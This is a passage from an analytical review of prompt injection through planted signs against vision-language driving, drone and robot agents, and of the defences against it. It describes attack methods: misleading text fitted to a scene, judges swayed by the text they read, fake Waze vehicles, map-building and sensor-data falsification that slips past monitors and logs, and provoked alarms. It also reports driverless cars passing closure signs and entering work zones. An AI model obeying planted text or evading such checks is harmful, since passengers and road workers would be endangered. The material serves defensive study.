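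Compressing the image did better and cut the success rate to between 3% and 8%. It also removed nearly all the effect of noise designed to carry a helpful message, but that loss matters little because genuine warnings aren't posted as invisible noise. Noise is also a smaller worry for vehicles than for photo software. Chang and colleagues consider it less feasible in the physical world, and noise calculated for Qwen steered InternVL in at most 14% of misleading cases and GPT-4o in about 1%.

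Time is a bigger problem on the road. The three calls have to run one after another, so if each took half a second, roughly what Aldeen and colleagues measured for their model, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 21 metres before it had a plan. Chang and colleagues suggest training smaller models to take over the first two calls.

### Case studies on a robot arm, a street and a rooftop

The evidence from driving and drones consists of individual examples. For driving, Chang and colleagues edited photographs of real streets and gave the agent six camera views. In one scene, the user told the agent to drive ahead, but a billboard read "turn right". The unprotected agent turned, while the agent protected by the three calls drove on. In the other, the unprotected agent ignored a "road closed" sign and the protected agent stopped. A test with a real robot arm gave similar results. Without the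 defence, the arm would have moved a toy despite a handwritten note that the paint was wet. With the defence, it gave a warning instead.

The rooftop case repeats CHAI's attack on a landing drone, in which text on an occupied roof labels it safe for landing. An agent using Qwen alone chose the occupied roof. With the three calls, the agent compared the text with the people visible on the roof, classified the text as misleading and chose a safe roof.

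Only the robot arm was physical in Chang and colleagues' tests, and one or two scenes per setting are too few to estimate an error rate. This is weak support for their claim that the results carry over reliably to physical deployments.

### How independent the evidence is

Of these cases, the rooftop comes closest to a consistency check, because the agent compared the sign's claim with other evidence about the same place. The people on the roof are partly independent of the sign, since whoever planted it could not easily remove them from the picture. But the agent sees the sign and the people through the same camera, and the same model interprets both. If the model misses a crowd in poor light on the first call, it will probably miss it on the third too. The Aldeen study had a stronger basis for comparison, because it checked the camera against a satellite position that reached the car through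 a separate channel.

It is also unclear how information about the people reaches the judge. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the second call receives the list of text and the user's instruction, but not the image. The first call must therefore have included the people in its description, because a list containing only the words "safe to land" would have given the judge nothing that contradicted them.

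In the billboard case, the judge had no second source of evidence about the world and compared the billboard's words with the user's instruction. This is a useful test of relevance because the attacker does not control the instruction, but it cannot establish whether a relevant sign is true.

The study's definitions also don't distinguish genuine signs from an attacker's. Text is helpful if following it leads to a plan that satisfies the safety constraints, and misleading if following it leads to a plan that departs from the user's intent or breaks those constraints. If the user says "drive forward" and a sign reads "road closed", stopping is safe but isn't what the user asked for. The sign is therefore both helpful and misleading, whether a road crew or an attacker put it up. To tell who did, the agent would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of closures.

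### When the judge reads the sign

A model has to read a sign to judge it, so the sign's words can influence the judgement. David C's point that language models have no inherent separation between data and instructions applies to the judge as much as to the planner. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that once the first call has transcribed a sign, its words can act as a "secondary textual injection".

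They name one of their seven wordings as a remaining threat for this reason. In their figures, that wording had little effect on misleading text, which succeeded only 1.3% of the time with it. However, the agent followed only 81% of helpful texts that included the wording, and 86% and 92% in two variants that combined it with others, compared with 97–100% for the rest. The wording seems to have made the agent less likely to heed genuine warnings.

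Stronger evidence comes from the middle column of the first table, where the agents received the list of text but had no judge. Misleading text succeeded more often with six of the seven models. Its success rate rose from 5.5% to 36% with Gemini and from 11.5% to 29% with Claude. Only GPT-4o was misled less often, although Chang and colleagues write that listing the text moderately suppresses misleading behaviour. With the other models, turning a sign into typed text appears to have given its words more authority. Adding the judge brought the rate back down, so the judge resisted most of the text in this dataset.

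*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that a small open model judging written documents missed 71% of injected instructions normally and 81% when the text also addressed the judge.

The newest of the seven models Chang and colleagues tested, GPT-5, came out in 2025. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested later models on a different judging task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had to judge whether images with misleading text added were real or AI-generated. On one of the paper's two datasets, the most effective text reversed 80% of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on real images and 97% of Sonnet 5's. Random words reversed only 7% and 9%, so the meaning of the text mattered much more than the space it covered.

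Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. Among models that can work with or without a reasoning step, Lee and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. In some examples the model cited the misleading text as evidence for its verdict, while in others it recognised the text and dismissed it. The task was to tell real photos from generated ones, which is a subtle judgement, and text might have less influence on an easier question, such as whether there are people on a roof. Still, these results give little reason to assume that newer models can safely judge whether to follow a sign.

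A partial remedy is to use a judge separate from the agent's own model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, photographed planted text through smart glasses and tested 12 models. Their filter reads the scene with text-recognition software, and a small language model then scores how likely each piece of text is to be an adversarial instruction. The filter blurs high-scoring text before the main model receives the image.

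When a user asked whether it was safe to walk ahead, planted text misled Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B every time without the filter and 15% of the time with it. For questions about directions, the rate for Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 54% to 8%. (The abstract gives 60% as the highest success rate in real settings, which does not match these results.)

The small model sees only the words, so it can judge whether they look like an attack but not whether they are true. Li and colleagues warn that discarding all scene text would make such devices less useful, but they don't report how many genuine signs their filter blurred. Without that figure, the filter may have only replaced errors from following injected text with errors from missing genuine signs.

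### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Other defences do not ask a model for a judgement. They collect several answers from the same model and look for disagreement among them. FlowGuard, which Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, presented at a machine-learning conference, compares answers based on a single input with the answer based on both. The model receives the user's question alone, then the image alone with a neutral request to describe it, then the question and image together. FlowGuard records only the probabilities of the first word of each answer, written here as P(q), P(i) and P(both), and calculates four numbers from them:

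Uᵢ = KL(P(both) ‖ P(q))

U_q = KL(P(both) ‖ P(i))

R = 1 − JSD(P(q) ‖ P(i))

S = [H(P(q)) + H(P(i))] / 2 − H(P(both))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second set of probabilities predicts the first. Uᵢ is large when adding the image greatly changes the answer suggested by the question alone, and U_q is large when adding the question greatly changes the answer suggested by the image alone. JSD is a symmetric version of KL, and R is high when the question and the image separately suggest similar answers. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and S is positive when the two inputs together leave the model more certain than either does on average.

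Suppose a model is choosing between two possible first words. Given only the question, it is split 50/50, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Given only the image, it is split 80/20, or 0.72 bits. The average is 0.86 bits. If both inputs together give 95/5, or 0.29 bits, then S is 0.86 − 0.29 = 0.57. If the inputs conflict and leave the model at 50/50, S is 0.86 − 1 = −0.14. In one of Yeon and colleagues' tests, S fell from 0.42 on ordinary inputs to −0.31 under attack.

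A program trained only on ordinary pairs of images and questions learns which combinations of the four numbers are normal and flags the rest. Yeon and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content. The jailbreak most similar to a planted sign puts forbidden instructions into an image as text. On a small open model, FlowGuard cut that attack's success rate from 82–85% to 7–8%. It added about 1.3 seconds and flagged 2.4% of ordinary inputs, which would mean a false alarm about every 42 seconds in a car that ran one check a second.

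The simplest of the four numbers, R, was a poor detector by itself. On one set of attacks that split the harmful meaning between text and image, R did worse than guessing, while S did well. Agreement between two inputs is weak evidence of safety when an attacker has designed them to work together.

More fundamentally, no threshold in FlowGuard could separate a genuine road sign from a planted one that looks the same in the same place, because the image and the question would be identical, and so would all four numbers. Strong influence from the image is not in itself suspicious, since a genuine "road closed" sign should change what the model does.

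Several other methods give a model altered copies of one image and compare its answers. Small changes break many attacks, so the answers diverge, whereas answers to ordinary images stay much the same. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this principle to classify 82.9% of image inputs correctly, though it was tested on models that are now very old. *Mitigating Visual Prompt Injection via Image Manipulation and Consensus Evaluation* (Chandwaney and Mukherjee) proposes a similar comparison between an image and simplified versions of it with fewer colours or only light and dark areas. If the answers differ, the system raises a flag or asks the user. *SALLIE* (2026) describes *JailGuard* and similar methods as broadly applicable because they need no access to the model's internals, but notes that they require repeated calls.

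*AVERT* (2026) reverses part of this logic to detect attacks that use image noise. In one example, the noise makes a model give a caption about zebras whatever the user asks. The detector flags an answer if it stays likely under unrelated questions but becomes much less likely once the suspect signal is removed from the image. A planted sign may not show this pattern, because a model asked an unrelated question about a street would not normally answer "road closed".

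Legible words also survive alterations that disrupt adversarial noise. When Lee and colleagues compressed and shrank their images, the misleading text fooled the model more often, apparently because the rest of the picture had become harder to judge. If the sign stays legible in every altered copy, the model can give the same wrong answer each time, so comparing the answers reveals no disagreement.

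## How attackers could defeat checks on signs

The argument from navigation needs a fourth premise, that an attacker cannot easily make the reference source agree with a false sign. No published attack appears to target a system that compares signs with independent sources, probably because few such systems exist. The evidence therefore comes from related work on altered images, traffic services, map-building software and simulated robots. The table lists four ways a check could fail, each with its closest counterpart in navigation.

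| How the check fails | Counterpart in navigation | Extra access the attacker needs | Shown on signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false content fits its references | A false route with the same turns as the real one | Knowledge of the scene, and sometimes of the check | Misleading printed text in four scenes, with no check in place |
| The reference is false too | False GNSS positions in a database of Wi-Fi transmitters | A way to put data into a traffic service, a map or the robot's software | No |
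| Several inputs change together | GNSS and Wi-Fi signals that agree on a false position | Control of every input involved | One small vehicle at a stop sign, with no independent check |
| The attacker provokes an alarm | A filter that rejects a correct laser position | Sometimes only ordinary objects on or near the road | No, but traffic cones have trapped real robotaxis |

### False content that fits the scene

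The context check in *Connecting the Dots* detects a misread stop sign because the objects around it do not fit the false label. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), some of whom also worked on that paper, later attacked the check in *ADC*. They altered photographs so that the recognition software mislabelled an object and the rest of the scene still appeared to match the false label. In one example, the software misread a car as a bicycle and also detected a person on it.

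The next table shows the share of attempts that both misled the software and passed the check, calculated from the study's separate rates for each outcome. VOC and COCO are the same photo collections as in *Connecting the Dots*.

| Aim of the attack | VOC, check ignored | VOC, check taken into account | COCO, check ignored | COCO, check taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread an object | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
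| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Show a false object | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

An attack that took the check into account was much more likely to succeed, even though the check was sensitive enough to flag 10% of unaltered images. That is far too many false alarms for a car, and raising the threshold to reduce them would have let more attacks through.

In the main test, the attacker knew every detail of the software and could change the whole image. Altered images passed the check about as often when Yin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew only its design and had to train a copy on similar photographs.

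How much of the scene the attacker could change mattered more. When the attacker could change only the target object's region, the success rate for showing a false object on VOC fell from 66% to 33%. Attacks also tended to fail more often in scenes with many objects, probably because more things had to fit together. These results are the most relevant to planted signs, since someone who plants a sign usually controls only one object in the scene. But the study used small digital changes to photographs, not readable signs, so the comparison is only an analogy. Yin and colleagues propose no remedy and describe robust context checking as an open problem.

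Attackers can also make readable text suit a scene. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, used a language model to choose misleading words relevant to both the picture and the question, then blended them into the image. On questions with two possible answers, the average error rate of four models rose from 12% to 44%. Text placed in the middle of the image without regard to the scene raised it to only 29%.

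Planted text raised GPT-4o's error rate on open-ended questions about driving by about 26 percentage points, from 47% to 73%. The measure apparently also counts the model's ordinary mistakes, which would explain the 47% rate on images with no planted text. Cao and colleagues also printed misleading text and placed it in four real scenes, where it misled several models. These four examples show that the effect can survive printing and rephotographing, but they are too few to estimate how often it does.

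None of these tests included a consistency check, and Cao and colleagues tested no defence at all, so the results do not show that such text would pass a check. ChatGPT rated how natural the text looked, giving average scores of about 5 to 6 out of 10, depending on the set of images, compared with 0 to 3 for simpler methods. The text was still far from fully natural, and a check trained to find misplaced objects might have detected some of it. The text also suggested false answers rather than giving instructions.

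Having to fit the scene also restricts the attacker. Cao and colleagues point out that natural-looking text must be short and can appear only in plausible places. In one of their tests, placing the text more naturally slightly reduced the attack's success rate. False navigation routes were similarly restricted, and Narain and colleagues measured how much of each city an attacker could still reach.

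No one appears to have made the equivalent measurement for signs, which would count the harmful commands that are consistent with the map, the surroundings and the traffic at a given place. If there were few, a check would be worth having even though a determined attacker could pass it.

### False traffic reports

A car could check a "road closed" sign against live traffic data, but much of that data comes from drivers' phones. Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic speeds from its users' positions and lets them report accidents, hazards and closures. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) showed that fake drivers could create traffic jams in Waze and change the routes it recommended. The study used the genuine app, so a more secure connection between the app and its servers would not have prevented the attack.

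Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, used software to simulate vehicles on Waze. They ran their tests on remote roads, mostly in the early morning, and stopped if a real user came near. On a road with no other Waze users, one slow fake vehicle was enough to make the map show a traffic jam. When vehicles reported different speeds, Waze gave extra weight to the majority, so a larger group of fake vehicles could outvote drivers who were moving normally.

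False reports of accidents and roadworks also spread from Waze to Google Maps without verification, although false traffic jams did not. A system that treated the two services as independent sources would have counted the same false report twice.

To limit the number of fake vehicles, Wang and colleagues proposed that phones confirm when they have been near each other. Two phones in passing cars would do this over short-range Wi-Fi. A vehicle that exists only in software cannot meet a real one, so it can connect to other users only through a real phone that the attacker owns. The service starts by trusting a few known locations, such as public Wi-Fi networks, and passes that trust along in several rounds:

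T′(v) = Σ T(u)·w(u,v) / W(u)

T′(v) is the new trust in phone v, and the sum covers every phone u that v has met. T(u) is the previous trust in u, w(u,v) is the number of times u and v have met, and W(u) is u's total number of meetings. Each phone therefore divides its trust among the phones it has met, in proportion to how often it met them. After a few rounds, the service adjusts for how many connections each phone has and treats the lowest-ranked phones as suspicious.

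In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones, the method ranked a random fake user below a random real one more than 98% of the time when all the fakes connected through one real phone. An attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance. The simulation used a mathematical model of how often people meet, so the figures for a real city could differ. The defence makes it expensive to fake many vehicles, but it does not stop someone with one real phone from reporting a false speed, which may be enough on an empty road.

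Real phones can also give a false picture of traffic. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart holding 99 phones through Berlin and made traffic jams appear on Google Maps, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). He confirmed in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the demonstration was real. Google Maps treated the group of phones as a line of cars. Authenticating the phones' positions would not have exposed the false jam, because the phones were where they reported being.

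These results are at least six years old, and both services may filter such data better now. None of the demonstrations involved a sign, but by analogy, phone data would be a poor check on a sign in a quiet street, where few real drivers could contradict a false report.

### False maps and false sensor data

A stored map is harder to falsify because the attacker would have to change it before the car arrives. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, note that earlier attacks on map data require access to the servers that hold it. They study a newer method, in which a car builds a local map from its cameras as it drives. The method keeps maps current and costs less than surveying, and they report that companies including Mobileye and Li Auto have adopted it.

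Someone at the roadside can affect a map built this way during an attack, so it loses the main advantage of a stored map. Lou and colleagues found that two mapping models tended to draw both sides of a road alike. Even without interference, one model drew 60 of 100 forks and other asymmetric scenes as symmetric. When the researchers interfered with the cameras' view, up to 44% of the targeted routes became unreachable on the map. They also caused mapping errors in tests with a vehicle at five real locations. Training the models on more asymmetric scenes made the attack less effective.

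*TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of interference often fails because the model can infer the shape of one road edge from another that is still visible. When the attack also suppressed the second edge, the share of unreachable destinations rose by 25–28 percentage points compared with undisturbed images.

Both studies altered road edges and lanes, and neither tested signs. Lou and colleagues warn that a false local map could mislead many cars if one car uploaded it to a shared map, but they did not demonstrate this. If it happened, the shared map would be unreliable in the same way as the Wi-Fi databases that took in false GNSS positions from phones.

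An attacker can also falsify a reference inside the robot. In a simulation, *RIPA* inserted false obstacle data through software rather than by making a laser scanner misread its surroundings. The data misled one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in all 90 trials. Doing the same on a real robot would require access to the messages between its components.

*RIPA* acknowledges that someone with this access could send driving commands directly. False obstacle data is harder to notice because the robot's own model then chooses the movement. That movement matches the recorded obstacles, so neither a monitor that compares the two nor a person who reads the log afterwards will find a mismatch. The study recommends authenticating the robot's internal messages, which many robots do not do by default.

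The same study tested a filter for written and spoken instructions. Of 570 attempts with disguised instructions, 58 (10.2%) got through. All 58 came from two of the 19 wordings, so different wordings could have given a very different percentage. The filter did not inspect the obstacle data, so this figure does not measure how well the filter would protect a robot from a false reference.

A simple formula shows how much a falsified reference would weaken a check on signs. Let m be the share of planted signs that the check misses when the reference is genuine, and q the share of attacks in which the attacker also makes the reference agree. The new share of missed signs is

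m′ = q + (1 − q)·m

If m is 10% and attackers falsify the reference in one in five attacks, the check misses 28% of planted signs. The false-alarm rate on genuine signs stays the same, so the operator could not detect the problem by monitoring false alarms.

### Several inputs at once

Each additional source makes an attack harder if it requires separate access. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) altered both a stop sign and the user's command to a small vehicle. The vehicle disobeyed the sign in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 when they altered only the command. This attack required control of the user's command. The defences the researchers tried on other tasks lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points on average.

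Suppose an attacker can falsify any one reference with probability q. If each needs separate access and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability of falsifying all n references is

qⁿ

If an attacker has a 30% chance of compromising each of three references independently, the chance of compromising all three is 2.7%. If one point of access reaches all three, the chance is 30%, and the extra references add no protection. The internal messages in *RIPA* are one such shared point of access. A camera can be another if a system compares a sign only with other parts of the same image. A language model that both reads and judges the sign adds another shared weakness, because the sign's words can influence its judgment.

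The PercepGuard simulations give some idea of how much separate sensors help. An attacker who falsified the camera, speed and lidar data together succeeded more often than one who falsified only the camera image, but still failed most of the time.

Liu and Papadimitratos's defence for phones, which compares many small groups of transmitters, would be harder to use for signs. A phone in a city may receive signals from dozens of transmitters, but a car that sees a new "road closed" sign may have only a map, a few passing vehicles and perhaps one signed message to check it against.

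### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker who only wants to stop a vehicle may not need to pass the check. If the vehicle stops whenever its sources conflict, the attacker can stop it with a sign that contradicts the map.

Robotaxis are already easy to stop on purpose. In autumn 2026, a man in Denver repeatedly blocked Waymo cars and threw eggs at them. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that he stopped the cars with his own car and then trapped them with traffic cones, which Waymo cars treat as marking off-limits areas. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports about 30 eggings since Waymo began service in the city in September. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it saw no damage.

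The cones were real, and the reports don't suggest that the cars misidentified them. No sign or consistency check was involved. The case shows that attackers can immobilise a car with real objects that it correctly stops for, and comparing its sensor readings would not reveal the attack. The closest equivalent in navigation is jamming.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for harmless situations that make a self-driving car stop or abandon a manoeuvre. They tested the planning software in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine previously unknown flaws, seven of which could make the car stop permanently. In some cases, the car stopped for a cardboard box or parked bicycle that was completely off the road, because the software left such a large safety margin around objects that it could conclude an open lane was blocked.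 In another case, a vehicle following behind made the car abandon a lane change it needed.

The case studies used simulation and recorded sensor data, so they do not show how often a commercial robotaxi would react this way. The attacker only had to place ordinary objects or drive nearby, and needed no access to the car. Wan and colleagues built a testing tool that developers can use before release. It takes rules about when a car should not change its plan and searches for situations in which the software breaks them. For example, a car should not change its plan because of an object that is outside the car's lane and leaves enough room to pass.

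Human help does not always solve the problem quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near cones that were not blocking its way. The car called remote operators twice, which made matters worse, and the passengers waited more than ten minutes before a road assistance team arrived. If a check on signs sent every alarm to a remote operator, an attacker could use up the operators' time as well as the passengers'.

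Making cars less cautious creates other risks. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars had entered work zones. No attacker was involved. The state's motor vehicle department called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. A car that drove past cones more readily would be harder to trap in the way seen in Denver, but it would also put road crews in greater danger.

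The same conflict arises after an alarm about a sign. Let p be the probability that the sign is planted, C(obey) the harm from obeying a planted sign, and C(ignore) the harm from ignoring a genuine one. If these are the only two choices, ignoring the sign is better only when

p·C(obey) > (1 − p)·C(ignore)

In the earlier example, where signed messages confirmed most genuine changes to the map, one in 11 of the remaining mismatches was a planted sign. Ignoring a mismatched sign would make sense only if obeying a planted one did more than ten times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one. That might be true of a sign that sends a car the wrong way down a motorway, but it is unlikely to be true of "road closed", because obeying a false closure usually causes a detour, while ignoring a real one can kill a road worker.

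An attacker might also try to make a system reject genuine information. In the FusionRipper attack on navigation, false satellite positions led the filter to discard correct laser readings. In their study of Waze, Wang and colleagues warned that if a service ignored all inconsistent reports, attackers could disable it by sending inconsistent data. No published study appears to have demonstrated that falsifying the source used to check a genuine road sign can make an agent ignore the sign, so this risk is inferred for signs.

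An incident in Denver shows how real traffic can contradict a genuine sign without any attacker. On 20 September 2026, a driverless Waymo entered a street market while vendors were setting up, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market*. A local television station reported that someone had moved the barricades aside for vendors and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign, but the organisers said the car drove around the barricades.

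Neither account shows whether the vendor's vehicle influenced the Waymo's decision. But a check that compared the sign with traffic would have counted that vehicle as evidence that the road was open, even though the vendor had permission to enter and the Waymo did not.
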